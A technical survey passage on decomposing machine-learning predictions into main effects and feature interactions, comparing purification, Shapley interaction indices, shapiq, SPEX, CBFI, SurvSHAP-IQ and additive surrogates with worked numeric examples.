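Lengerich and colleagues start with a model that is already a sum of tables, one for each group of features. They compute hierarchical components by subtracting averages from the larger tables and adding them to the smaller ones, so they don't need to solve a system of equations.

The function that returns 1 only if both features are 1 has a table with three zeros and a 1. Suppose first that all four combinations are equally likely. The row for x₁ = 1 averages ½, so the algorithm subtracts ½ from that row and adds it to the main effect of x₁ = 1. The columns now average −¼ and ¼, and the algorithm moves these amounts to the main effect of x₂. The table then contains ¼ where the features agree and −¼ where they differ, so every row and column averages zero. Finally, the algorithm moves the average of each main effect into the constant. The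 model's output never changes, because every amount subtracted from one table is added to another.

If the features agree 80% of the time, the row and column averages must be weighted, and centring the columns moves the row averages away from zero. The algorithm therefore repeats both steps. The interaction at (1, 1) goes from 1 to 0.2, 0.04, 0.136 and 0.078, and eventually settles at 0.1, the hierarchical value in the earlier table.

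In experiments with random tables, Lengerich and colleagues found that the first round removed almost all of the error. When features are strongly correlated, the error can shrink more slowly than their stated bound, under which it at least halves with every step. With two yes-or-no features, every step after the first multiplies the error by the size of their correlation, so at a correlation of 0.9, another round of one step over rows and one over columns leaves 81% of it. The procedure still converges, and each round takes little computation.

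The analyst also has to choose the weights. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights, the shares observed in the training data, and a mixture of the two. They applied all three to additive models that imitated COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The choice changed the size of the main effects and occasionally their sign.

For a table of two features, purification needs only the share of cases in each cell, and it can use the observed shares, although Bénard objects that it requires a known input distribution. The practical problem is that combining the thresholds of all the trees produces a very fine grid, in which many cells contain few cases or none. TreeHFD avoids this by handling each tree separately.

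Before purification, the interaction of latitude and longitude in a boosted model of Californian house prices placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This artefact disappeared after the algorithm moved the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas into the main effects.

Ko's description of the algorithm as tailored to tree ensembles is only partly fair. None of the steps refers to a tree, but they do need a piecewise-constant function and tables small enough to store. A black-box model with six yes-or-no features has a single table of 64 cells, which an analyst can fill with 64 queries and then purify exactly. With ten features of ten intervals each, the table would have ten billion cells. Boosted trees of depth 2 avoid this because they give each pair of features its own small table. The algorithm depends on low order rather than on trees, which are a convenient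 way to get it. An analyst could also get small tables by first fitting trees to a black-box model's outputs, but the result would explain the fitted trees, including their errors.

### Gaussian processes: summing over interactions without listing them

A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new input with each of its n training points and adding up the similarities, each multiplied by a learned weight α. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, study a version in which the similarity is itself a sum over groups of features. For one training point, let z_i be the similarity between its value and the new input's value on feature i, shifted so that it averages zero over that feature. The group S then contributes the product of its z's, multiplied by a weight σ² that depends only on the group's size. The component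 is

f_S(x_S) = σ²_|S| · Σ α · Π z_i, with the product over the features i in S and the sum over the training points.

Any single component is thus available from a short formula, with no averaging over background rows. There are still 2^d of them, but Shapley values need only certain sums. The Shapley value of feature i is

Σ α · z_i · (σ²₁ + σ²₂·e₁/2 + σ²₃·e₂/3 + … + σ²_d·e_(d−1)/d), summed over the training points,

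where e_q is the sum of the products of the z's over all groups of q other features. Identities that go back to Newton give these sums without going through the groups. For three numbers a, b and c, for example,

ab + ac + bc = ½·[(a + b + c)² − (a² + b² + c²)],

so the sum over pairs follows from the sum of the numbers and the sum of their squares. The higher sums follow from higher powers in the same way.

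Mohammadi and colleagues state that the computation needed to explain one prediction is proportional to n·d². They derive this figure for a single feature, and repeating the calculation for all d features would raise it to n·d³. However, n·d² is still achievable for all the features, because one can compute the sums once for the full set and then remove each feature's contribution in turn.

In timings with 500 training points, a program that listed all subsets of features took more than 2,600 seconds for 22 features and did not finish within five hours for 25. The recursive method took 0.62 seconds for 22 features and a few seconds for 100. It also gives a variance for each Shapley value, which reflects the uncertainty in the model's prediction. For one building in a dataset on energy efficiency, two features had similar average Shapley values, but one was much less certain.

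This is faster than anything possible for an unrestricted black-box model, and it doesn't assume that high-order interactions are small. It works because each training point contributes products of one-feature terms. It requires access to those terms and the learned weights, which can't be recovered from outputs alone. The result is only one number per feature, so an analyst who wants particular interactions has to compute them one by one. The shift of each z uses only that feature's own distribution, so even when features are correlated, the components are those obtained by drawing each absent feature independently.

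### Models that are additive by design

Some models are sums of low-order functions by design. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) consists of boosted trees that each use one feature or one pair of features. GAMI-Net, a neural additive model, uses a small neural network for each feature and for selected pairs. To explain a prediction, the software evaluates each function at x, and the values add up to the prediction without any averaging. Neither model has interactions among more than two features. According to Bénard, both are often about as accurate as ordinary boosted trees.

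A pairwise term may still contain main effects. EBMs reduce this problem by fitting all main effects before any interactions, but this is not always enough. In a model of deaths in intensive care, Lengerich and colleagues found that purification noticeably changed the main effect of blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many interactions, but barely changed the main effect of age.

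For an EBM, purification works directly on the stored tables. GAMI-Net uses smooth functions instead of tables, but the theorem of Hiabu and colleagues covers any sum of functions. Its marginal components can be found by averaging each pairwise network over the background values of one or both of its features, then moving the averages into the main effects and the constant.

An additive form does not guarantee a good model. In Bénard's simulation, the true function ignores x₅ and x₆, but the EBM had small non-zero main effects for both because they were correlated with the other features. The total error of these two effects stayed near 0.025 as the sample grew from 10,000 to 40,000, while TreeHFD's fell from 0.0020 to about 0.0006. Bénard treats this as a weakness of EBM for estimating the hierarchical decomposition. But the curves still explain the EBM correctly, because the model did mistakenly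 learn to use x₅ and x₆.

GAMI-Net can miss an interaction because it includes one only if the features involved have main effects. If x₃ and x₄ were independent, the product x₃·x₄ would have no main effects, and GAMI-Net would leave it out. A model of either type explains only its own predictions. An organisation that already relies on another model has to replace it, or train an additive model to imitate it and accept the approximation error.

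### What each structure buys

In the table, D is the depth of a tree, F is the number of features it splits on, n is the number of training points and d is the number of features.

| Model class and method | Property used | Output | Exactness | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree ensembles: path-dependent TreeSHAP | Stored branch weights | Shapley values, optionally pairs | Can stay wrong with unlimited data if features are correlated | About D²·2^D per tree and prediction |
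| Tree ensembles: FastPD in glex | Leaves are boxes that involve few features | All marginal components | Exact for the chosen background rows | At most about 2^(D+F) per tree, times the number of predictions plus background rows |
| Tree ensembles: TreeHFD | Thresholds define small grids | Hierarchical components, by default up to pairs | Approximate, improves with more data | Linear in data points, exponential in depth |
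| Sums of small tables: purification | Piecewise-constant, low-order terms | Hierarchical components for chosen weights | Exact in the limit | A few passes over all cells, more if features are strongly correlated |
| Gaussian processes with additive kernels | Similarities multiply across features | Shapley values that cover all orders | Exact, with absent features drawn separately | About n·d² per prediction |
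| EBMs and GAMI-Net | The model stores its low-order terms | Components up to pairs | Exact for the model, once purified | One evaluation of each term, plus purification once |

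## Scoring interactions for one prediction by querying the model

An analyst can estimate the value function v(S) for any group of features S by running the model, without reading its trees, tables or kernels. The methods in this section explain one prediction at a time and, with small exceptions, return numbers that hold for that input, not functions that an analyst could plot and reuse. They differ mainly in how they combine the components into these numbers.

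### How a list of interactions became one score per feature

Early general-purpose explanation methods hid one feature at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. This fails when one feature can substitute for another. If a model computes the logical OR of two inputs and both are 1, hiding either one leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero. *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja, 2009) proposed looking at every subset of the features instead.

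*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) requires the contributions of all subsets of S to sum to v(S) − v(∅), and solves for them from the smallest subsets upwards. This is Möbius inversion, so the contributions are the components at x under a reference distribution that makes all combinations of feature values equally likely. In the OR example, v is ¾ when neither input is known and 1 otherwise. Each input therefore contributes ¼, and the pair contributes −¼ because either input alone determines the output.

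A model-agnostic decomposition of single predictions was thus in print fifteen years before Ko's paper. The problem was that it required exponential computation in two ways, since there are 2^d subsets and each v(S) is an average over all combinations of the absent features' values. The 2009 method avoided the averaging by retraining the classifier on only the features in S. But that requires the training data and the learning algorithm, so it is not a query method, and it still requires retraining for every subset.

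The 2010 paper avoids both problems by no longer listing each subset's contribution separately. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead split each contribution equally among the subset's members and prove that the resulting scores are the Shapley values, which one can estimate by sampling. To score feature i, the algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random input y.
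2. In y, replace the values of all features that come before i in the order with their values in x, and query the model.
3. Replace the value of feature i as well, query again, and record the change in the output.

The average change is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value. When the model outputs a probability, each change lies between −1 and 1, so about 65,000 samples per feature are enough to bring 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their true values, regardless of the number of features. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's experiments, about a thousand samples per feature already gave fairly small errors. On a laptop of the time, most explanations took less than a minute, but one for a boosted model with 279 features took more than an hour.

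The drawback was that the output no longer included the −¼ interaction from the OR example. Each input now gets ⅛, and nothing shows that the two overlap. Štrumbelj and Kononenko left finding the most important individual interactions to future work. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, extended their method, and SHAP kept the single score per feature.

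In *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013) note that the sampling assumes independent features. For each value of a feature, they also average the feature's scores over many inputs with that value, and they plot the averages as a curve. The curve is a function of one feature, but it describes the whole population and mixes the feature's main effect with shares of its interactions.

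### Adding features in one order

Break Down, a method from 2018, adds the features in a single order and reports how much v changes at each step. For a model without interactions, every order gives the same numbers. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) shows how much the numbers can differ when a model has interactions. In its example, a random forest predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic and gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. Adding his sex first lowers the prediction by 19 percentage points, and there are then two ways to continue.

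| Order | Effect of age | Effect of class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class before age | +81.2 | −6.6 |
| Age before class | +26.6 | +48 |

Travelling in second class counts against him in one order and strongly in his favour in the other. In both columns the numbers differ by 54.6 points, which is the interaction of age and class once his sex is known. The feature that comes last receives the whole interaction. Gosiewska and Biecek therefore use the spread of a feature's scores over random orders as a warning sign of interactions.

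The number of orders grows factorially, so nobody can compare them all. Gosiewska and Biecek's iBreakDown chooses one order and lets two interacting features enter together. *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, a textbook chapter, works through the example of an eight-year-old boy who travelled first class on a fare of 72. The forest's average prediction is 0.235, and its prediction for him is 0.422.

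The method first computes v(i) − v(∅) for each feature, which gives 0.270 for age, 0.185 for class, 0.143 for fare and −0.125 for being male. It then computes the interaction of every pair. Fare and class together raise the prediction by only 0.098, because a fare of 72 was high for the ship but below the median for first class. Their interaction is therefore −0.231. Finally, the method ranks features and pairs by absolute size and works down the list, skipping any entry with a feature it has already used. The resulting order, with reported contributions, is age (+0.269), fare and class together (+0.039), sex (−0.083) and three minor features (−0.038 combined).

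The +0.039 is the whole change in v when fare and class become known after age. It includes their main effects and their interactions with age, so it is not an interaction in the sense used so far. Two of the interactions it includes can be calculated from the chapter's table of values. The interaction of fare and age is −0.164, larger in size than the effect of sex, but the method cannot show it because both features have already been used. The interaction of age, fare and class is about +0.205, larger than the effect of class alone, and the method never computes it.

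For d features, iBreakDown needs d·(d + 1)/2 values of v to choose the order, or 28 for the seven features here. It returns numbers for one input. According to the chapter, the ranking involves no significance test and can be unreliable in small samples. According to RDocumentation, one setting in the R package controls how often interactions appear. The user can also fix the order by hand, so whether an explanation contains an interaction depends partly on the user's choices.

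### Three ways to score a pair

Interaction indices use averaging to avoid having to choose an ordering of the features. The analyst chooses a maximum group size k, usually 2, and gets a score for each group of up to k features. Each index has its own rule for dividing any larger interactions in the model among these groups.

The oldest of the three, the **Shapley interaction index**, goes back to Grabisch and Roubens (1999). For a pair i and j, take any set M of other features and calculate

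v(M, i, j) − v(M, i) − v(M, j) + v(M),

which is the interaction of i and j when the features in M are already known. The index averages this over all M, with equal total weight for each size of M. In terms of the components at x, the score of a group S is

Σ f_T / (|T| − |S| + 1), summed over all groups T that contain S.

Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal introduced the **Shapley–Taylor index** in 2020. Groups of fewer than k features receive their own component, f_S. A group of exactly k features receives its own component plus a share of every larger interaction that contains it. The index divides each larger interaction equally among the groups of size k within it.

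**Faith-Shap**, from a 2023 paper by Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, treats the problem as curve fitting. It chooses scores φ_S whose sums come as close as possible to the value function, minimising

Σ μ(T) · [v(T) − Σ φ_S]²,

where the outer sum runs over all subsets T and the inner sum over all groups S inside T with at most k features. The fit must be exact for the empty set and for the full set. The weight μ(T) is the one that Kernel SHAP uses, and it is largest for very small and very large subsets.

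The earlier function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₂·x₃ shows the differences. At (1, 1, 1), each of its five terms is a component equal to 1. With k = 2, the list excludes the three-way interaction.

| Group | Component | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 1 | 1.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.83 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
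| x₁ and x₃ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 4 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |

The prediction is 5. The Shapley interaction scores add up to more than that, because a single feature's score is its full Shapley value, which already includes its share of the interactions. The n-Shapley values correct this overcount, and for this function they equal the Faith-Shap scores. With four or more features the two can differ. For example, a lone four-way interaction of 1 adds 0.333 to each pair's n-Shapley value but 0.3 to its Faith-Shap score.

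Shapley–Taylor does not change the main effects and splits the three-way interaction equally among the pairs, a third to each. Faith-Shap adds half of the interaction to each pair and subtracts a sixth from each main effect, so its sums differ from v by 1/6 for each of the six subsets between the empty and the full set. Shapley–Taylor is exact for single features but is off by 1/3 for each pair, which makes its total squared error twice as large. The components match v for every subset except the full one, where their sum is off by 1.

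An analyst therefore has a reason to prefer Faith-Shap for predicting the effect of removing a few features, and Shapley–Taylor for keeping main effects undistorted. But all three indices, like the n-Shapley values, give the pair x₁ and x₃ a nonzero score even though its component is zero. All of these scores are numbers at x, and a pair's score can depend on features outside the pair, so it is not the value of a function of those two features unless the model has no larger interactions.

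### Estimating the indices with shapiq

The Python library shapiq, which Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes these indices from queries. If the model has few features, shapiq evaluates v for all subsets of them. Otherwise, it offers two main approaches.

The first method uses the fact that every score is a weighted sum of v(T) over all subsets T, with known weights. The program draws subsets at random, multiplies each v(T) by its weight in the score, and divides by the probability of drawing T. The average of these results is an unbiased estimate of the score. Each v(T) contributes to the estimates for all groups.

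Alternatively, the program can fit a regression, with the sampled values of v as data and the scores as unknown coefficients, by solving a weighted least-squares problem like the one that defines Faith-Shap. If the model has no interactions above order k, the regression can recover every score exactly from about as many subsets as there are scores, whereas random averaging would still leave some noise.

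*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compares estimators of this kind on four datasets with 10 to 16 features. Regression was the most accurate, but only when the number of sampled subsets exceeded the number of scores. It was unstable with 64 subsets. Counting the constant, single features and pairs, there are 56 scores for 10 features and 137 for 16, so 64 subsets are barely enough for 10 features and too few for 16.

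Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, reports the accuracy and running time of n-Shapley values up to pairs, calculated with shapiq. Oh fitted random forests, boosted trees and neural networks to noisy samples from functions with eight features and known interactions. Evaluating all 256 subsets with 100 background rows required 25,600 queries and took 0.09 to 1.8 seconds per prediction. For functions with k interacting pairs, an average of 94% to 95% of the k highest-scoring pairs did interact. Oh also hid five interacting pairs among 10 to 100 features and used the scores to find 79% to 83% of them, in 1 to 11 seconds.

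The scores were less stable than one would expect from these rates. When Oh redrew the background rows and repeated the explanation, the score of a true pair varied by 31% of its average size. An analyst can therefore trust the ranking of the strongest pairs more than their exact scores.

Shapiq was available about a year before Ko's paper. For scores up to pairs on a few dozen features, it is model-agnostic, instance-level and reasonably fast. However, it returns index values rather than component functions.

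### Long inputs and sparse recovery

Methods for explaining language models treat each word or sentence of a prompt as a feature that can be masked. A prompt with 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so a regression on pairs alone would need about half a million runs of the model. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few groups of words or sentences matter, so it doesn't have to list them all.

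It starts by writing the output for a masked set M as

v = Σ F(T) · (−1)^(number of members of T that are masked), summed over all groups T.

The numbers F(T) are Fourier coefficients. If only one of them is non-zero, the sign of the output for each query shows whether the mask covers an odd or an even number of T's members. With 1,000 features and at most five members in T, 50 well-chosen masks are enough to identify T. Such masks come from error-correcting codes, which use the same kind of parity check to locate a few wrong bits in a long message.

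When several coefficients are non-zero, SPEX queries the model on structured families of masks. Adding and subtracting the outputs within a family groups the coefficients into bins and gives the sum of each bin. If a bin holds only one large coefficient, the parity checks identify it. The algorithm then subtracts that coefficient from the other bins that contain it, which may leave another bin with only one large coefficient, and the process repeats. The number of queries grows roughly as the product of the number of non-zero coefficients, the maximum order and the logarithm of the number of features.

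On long-text tasks, SPEX handled inputs with about 1,000 features and reproduced the outputs of language models up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give one score per feature. It needed tens of thousands of model runs for one explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it also uses the fact that, in language models, a large interaction usually comes with interactions among its subsets. Boosted trees find such patterns easily because each split builds on earlier ones. ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs for random masks and then extracts the coefficients from the trees.

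The lower bound on queries applies to both methods. A more practical problem is that a method can reproduce the outputs well and still get the components wrong. For example, if the only component for three words is a three-way interaction of 1, it corresponds to eight Fourier coefficients of ⅛ each. If the algorithm misses only the coefficient for all three words, its predictions are off by ⅛ for every mask, and it still reproduces 86% of the variance. But converting the remaining coefficients into components gives −¼ for each word, ½ for each pair and 0 for the triple. Both methods again produce numbers for only one prompt, so a new prompt requires new queries.

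### One total for all of a feature's interactions

Another way to save queries is to add up all the interactions of a feature without asking which other features take part. Sejong Oh's localized case-based feature importance (CBFI) does this with four versions of the input. For a background row z, the model runs on

- z itself,
- z with feature i set to its value in x,
- x with feature i set to its value in z,
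- x itself.

The change from the first version to the second is the feature's standalone effect. The change from the third to the fourth is its effect in context, when all other features already have their values from x. CBFI averages each change over the background rows and reports the difference between the two averages as the interaction effect.

Under marginal averaging, the standalone effect is the main effect f_i(x_i), and the effect in context is the full effect that *GRANITE* also uses. The interaction effect is the sum of all interactions that contain feature i. In the three-feature function at (1, 1, 1), x₁ has a standalone effect of 1 and an effect in context of 3, so its interactions add up to 2. The method returns numbers rather than component functions, although the standalone effect is the value of a proper component. Each interaction is counted once for every feature in it,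 so the interaction effects of different features overlap and the numbers do not add up to the prediction.

Oh estimates that scoring takes about 3·n·d + n queries, where n is the number of background rows and d is the number of features. For a census dataset with 81 features and n = 100, that is 24,400 queries. On six datasets, scoring took 1 to 3 seconds per prediction for most models and about 10 seconds for random forests.

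*Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) made strong claims for an early form of the method. In a test with one interacting pair, CBFI gave the interacting features an average interaction of 1.1716 and the other features 0.0006, a ratio of 1,952.7, compared with 41.9 for SHAP interaction values. The CBFI ratio means little, however, because its denominator is so close to zero that a further 0.0006 of noise would halve the ratio. The paper also concluded that smoking had almost no main effect in a model of medical insurance charges, and that alcohol affected predicted wine quality only through interactions.

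Both conclusions changed within a month. In the November 2026 version of *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh attributes the near-zero standalone effect of smoking in earlier work to a faulty rule, which credited a feature with a standalone effect only if it matched the full model's accuracy by itself. Under the new definition, smoking and alcohol both act mainly on their own. CBFI's advantage over other methods also disappeared. On fitted models, 86% to 91% of its top-ranked pairs were correct, slightly fewer than with shapiq, and its largest false interactions were somewhat bigger than shapiq's.

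The new version's main contribution is a set of labels for how a feature acts. Oh motivates them with two yes-or-no conditions, each true half the time.

| Model and input | Standalone effect of x₁ | Effect in context | Interaction | Effect of the other feature alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR, both conditions hold | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| AND, only the first holds | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

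The first row is the example that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used in 2010. In both rows x₁ has no effect in context, and the interaction is −0.25. But in the OR model x₁ is redundant because the other condition already produces the output, while in the AND model the unmet condition prevents x₁ from having an effect. The last column distinguishes the two cases. CBFI labels x₁ redundant if the rest of the input moves the output in the same direction as x₁ would, by enough to replace the lost effect. Otherwise, it labels x₁ gated. The remaining labels are inactive, standalone, amplified and reversed.

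On fitted models, CBFI recognised 74% of redundant and 76% of gated cases. The sign and size of the Shapley interaction scores never separated redundant from gated cases, but this test left out the effect of the other features. When Oh added this effect, calculated from the same Shapley scores, the scores identified 88% to 91% of all cases correctly, compared with 86% to 88% for CBFI. The labels are therefore useful, but an analyst can also get them from Shapley scores without using CBFI.

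The insurance model shows what they add to a single score. Smoking had an average standalone effect of about $18,800 for the smokers in the sample. On average, interactions added $7,198 for seven smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and subtracted $8,804 for smokers below 30. Oh also compared pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values across four datasets, and 45% to 57% of the pairs had different labels. This comparison included only the 812 of 3,360 cases with a confident label other than inactive.

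The labels depend on how large an effect must be to count. On fitted models, 60% to 70% of the labels agreed with those for the true function when the threshold was 1% of the output's standard deviation, and 95% agreed when it was 10%. Oh has not yet tested whether the labels help people understand a model.

### Predictions that change over time

Survival models, which doctors use to predict how long patients will live, return a curve over time instead of the single number we have considered so far. Langbein and colleagues' SurvSHAP-IQ method decomposes this curve separately at each point in time. It returns n-Shapley values, usually for single features and pairs. For one patient, each value is a function of time but not of the features.

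The interactions found in a survival model depend on the scale of its output, as they do with a classifier's probabilities. The hazard is the momentary risk of death for someone still alive. In the widely used Cox model, the logarithm of the hazard is a sum of main effects. Langbein and colleagues prove that decomposing the hazard itself, or the probability of survival, produces interactions even for this model. Suppose each of two features doubles the hazard, and an absent feature takes the value at which it has no effect. Together the features quadruple the hazard, but adding their separate effects would only triple it, and the difference is an interaction.

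| Scale | Neither feature | One feature | Both | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-hazard, relative to baseline | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Hazard, relative to baseline | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Probability of survival, early | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | −0.06 |
| Probability of survival, late | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The interaction in survival is negative at first and positive later, although the two features act independently on the log-hazard. By the later date, a patient with one of the features already has a low chance of survival, so adding the other can reduce it only slightly.

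An interaction that really does change over time can make a main effect in the decomposition change too, even if that main effect is constant in the underlying formula. In one of ten simulated scenarios, the log-hazard contains the term 0.2·x₁·x₃²·log(t + 1), where t is time, and the main effect of x₁ in the formula is constant. Because x₃² averages 1, averaging this term over x₃ leaves 0.2·x₁·log(t + 1), so the main effect of x₁ in the decomposition changes over time. Langbein and colleagues prove that, with independent features, a time-dependent interaction can affect smaller groups of features in this way on the log-hazard scale, but not larger ones. For the hazard and the probability of survival, it can affect both.

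They report that the scores in their simulations added up to the predictions almost perfectly, with errors below 0.015. This checks only the arithmetic, since n-Shapley values have the correct sum by definition. The curves for the true log-hazard are better evidence because they stayed constant for the terms that do not change over time and were zero for an interaction absent from the formula.

Langbein and colleagues also explain a model that predicts the survival of patients with eye cancer from nine features. A small tumour diameter and a low rate of cell division each raise predicted survival, but their interaction is negative, which they interpret as redundancy in the model. Measuring effects on the survival scale could alone produce the same pattern. If each of two favourable features halves the hazard, the early row of the table applies in reverse, and survival rises from 0.67 to 0.82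 with one feature and to 0.90 with both, again an interaction of −0.06. Repeating the analysis on the log-hazard scale would help distinguish the two explanations.

In a breast cancer model trained on 990 patients, Langbein and colleagues combined eight clinical features with the six most heavily weighted patches of a tissue image. For the one patient shown, the clinical features interacted with each other, as did the image patches, but the two groups did not interact. They also used up to 70 genomic features, but only computed scores for single features and pairs, and they describe estimating higher-order interactions as an open problem.

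## Fitting an additive surrogate once and reading it at any instance

The methods in the previous section need new queries to the model for each prediction they explain. An additive surrogate needs only one batch of queries, which the analyst uses to fit a sum of low-order components to the model's outputs over the whole population. The analyst can then explain any prediction by evaluating the fitted components at its input.

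1. Collect inputs, usually rows of the dataset, and query the model at each one.
2. Decide which components to fit, usually the constant, the main effects and the pairs, and choose a family of functions for them.
3. Adjust the components until their sum is close to the recorded outputs, under a condition that settles what belongs to the main effects and what to the interactions.
4. Evaluate each component at x.

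The surrogate approximates the model's predictions, so fitting it does not use real outcomes, such as whether a patient had a heart attack. For 20 features, computing the components up to pairs directly took 21,100 queries per prediction. A surrogate fitted to 10,000 queries gives approximate components for all predictions. The function families include grids, small neural networks, regression trees, the kernel functions of STRIDE and the density-weighted basis of Ferrere and colleagues.

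### Least squares on a grid

Maximum Interpretation Decomposition (MID) follows these steps almost literally. As Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, define it, the analyst picks a highest order m, usually 2, and looks for the components that minimise

E[(f(X) − Σ f_S(X_S))²], summed over all subsets S with at most m features.

The components must also satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, called strict centring. Anything the fit doesn't capture formally becomes a single component of all d features.

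A best fit always exists, but there may be several. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and the model returns x₁. Then the components a·x₁ and (1 − a)·x₂ together fit perfectly for any a. MID chooses the solution whose components have the smallest total squared size, which here means a = ½, so x₂ gets half of the effect although the model doesn't use it. The data can't show that x₂ is unused, because the two features never differ, but a single query with different values for x₁ and x₂ would.

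The R package midr represents each main effect as either a step function or a set of values at chosen points along the feature's range, joined by straight lines. Each pairwise interaction has one value at each point of a grid. The surrogate's output is linear in these values, so a standard least-squares solver finds them all at once, with the centring condition imposed along each grid line. TreeHFD solves a similar problem for each tree, but takes its grid from the tree's thresholds. In midr the grid is set separately, so fitting requires only the model's outputs and not its internal structure.

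Asashiba and colleagues demonstrate the package on a neural network with ten independent features. They trained the network on 2,000 noisy observations of

10·sin(π·x₁·x₂) + 20·(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10·x₄ + 5·x₅,

so the other five features are irrelevant. The surrogate had 10 main effects and 45 interactions. It left 0.12% of the variance of the network's outputs unexplained on the training inputs and 0.53% on 2,000 new ones, a reconstruction R² of 99.9% and 99.5%. This is an easy case, because the function has no interactions above pairs. Even so, the unexplained share was more than four times as large on new inputs, and Asashiba and colleagues warn that a good fit to the training inputs does not guarantee a good fit elsewhere.

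The running time depends mainly on the number of unknown values. These are the times for 10,000 rows, with 25 unknown values for each main effect and each pair.

| Features | Unknown values | Pivoted QR solver | Cholesky solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 250 | 0.7 s | 0.6 s |
| 8 | 900 | 5.0 s | 2.5 s |
| 16 | 3,400 | 50 s | 18 s |

The Cholesky solver is faster but cannot detect when the solution is not unique. The timings exclude queries, because the test decomposed a column of labels directly, but 10,000 queries would often take only about a second. The number of features is a more serious limit. With 81 features, the same settings give 83,025 unknowns, which 10,000 rows cannot determine, so the analyst would have to drop most of the pairs or use a coarser grid.

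Unlike marginal averaging, midr queries the model only at real rows, so two models that agree on every realistic input get the same explanation. Asashiba and colleagues call this property pragmatic stability. They tested it with 50 neural networks, each trained on 200 noisy observations of x₁ + x₂², where x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal. The networks agreed where there were data and differed elsewhere. The main effects from marginal averaging varied with the networks' behaviour in the empty regions, while those from MID and accumulated local effects stayed close to the true curves in every trial.

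### Small networks and stacked orthogonality

In *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, Kohler, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) fit a neural additive model to the outputs, with one small network for each component. They use a different condition, which they call stacked orthogonality. In a 2026 talk with the same title, Schmid, the paper's senior author, states the condition for each order k as requiring the sum of all components of that order to be uncorrelated with the sum of all lower-order components.

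As stated, the condition allows many decompositions, because it is only one equation per level. For the toy function x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂ with independent standardised features, the usual main effects x₁ and x₂ satisfy the equation, but so do 0.5·x₁ and 1.207·x₂ (rounded), with the rest of the function as the interaction. In practice, the fitting procedure selects one decomposition. After training, it works down from the highest order without retraining any of the networks. At each level, it finds the part of the summed interactions that lower-order terms can reproduce, subtracts it from that level and adds it to the lower-order terms. The remainder is uncorrelated with everything the lower-order networks can represent. For the toy function, this gives x₁, x₂ and 2·x₁·x₂.

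The levels' shares of the output variance then add up to 1. Schmid calls the combined share of main effects and pairwise interactions the "degree of interpretability". With two features, the procedure gives the same components as hierarchical orthogonality, so the interaction's share is again 44% for the toy function with a correlation of 0.3.

The real example is a random forest that predicts the health of streams around Chesapeake Bay from climate, land use and watershed characteristics. The target is an index from 0 to 100 based on samples of the small invertebrates living on the stream bed. The forest first appeared in *Explainable machine learning improves interpretability in the predictive modeling* (2022), which reports its predictions for 95,867 catchments in eight periods. With this many predictions, a method that needs new queries for each explanation would be tedious. Schmid reports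 that main effects account for 90.8% of the variance of the forest's predictions. Although this share is high, somebody managing one stream would want to know about the other 9.2%. Showing only the main effects would typically leave out about 0.3 standard deviations of the forest's output.

The 90.8% also measures how the variance divides between levels, not how closely the networks reproduce the forest. A surrogate can match every sampled output and still be wrong between them, so Schmid seems too relaxed about overfitting. Schmid argues that it is not a concern, because the forest's outputs contain no noise and the surrogate should match them as closely as possible. But the network's outputs in the midr example had no noise either, and the surrogate was still clearly worse on new inputs.

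Schmid gives no running time, but training the networks presumably takes most of the computation. He recommends averaging several fits from different starting weights. When there are many features, the analyst specifies the effects of interest and combines all the others in one final network that takes every feature as input.

### What a decomposition should satisfy

*Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function* (Iwasawa and Matsumori, 2024) proposes six requirements for comparing the many available conditions.

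- **Unbiasedness:** every component except the constant averages to zero.
- **Relevance:** if the model has no joint effect of the features in S, then f_S is zero. In particular, a feature that the model ignores has no main effect.
- **Lean decomposability:** a model that uses only the features in S is the sum of components within S.
- **Idempotence:** decomposing f_S again returns f_S as the component for S.
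- **Operational orthogonality:** decomposing f_S again returns zero for every other group.
- **Consistency with partial dependence:** if the features are independent, the components are the ones from marginal averaging.

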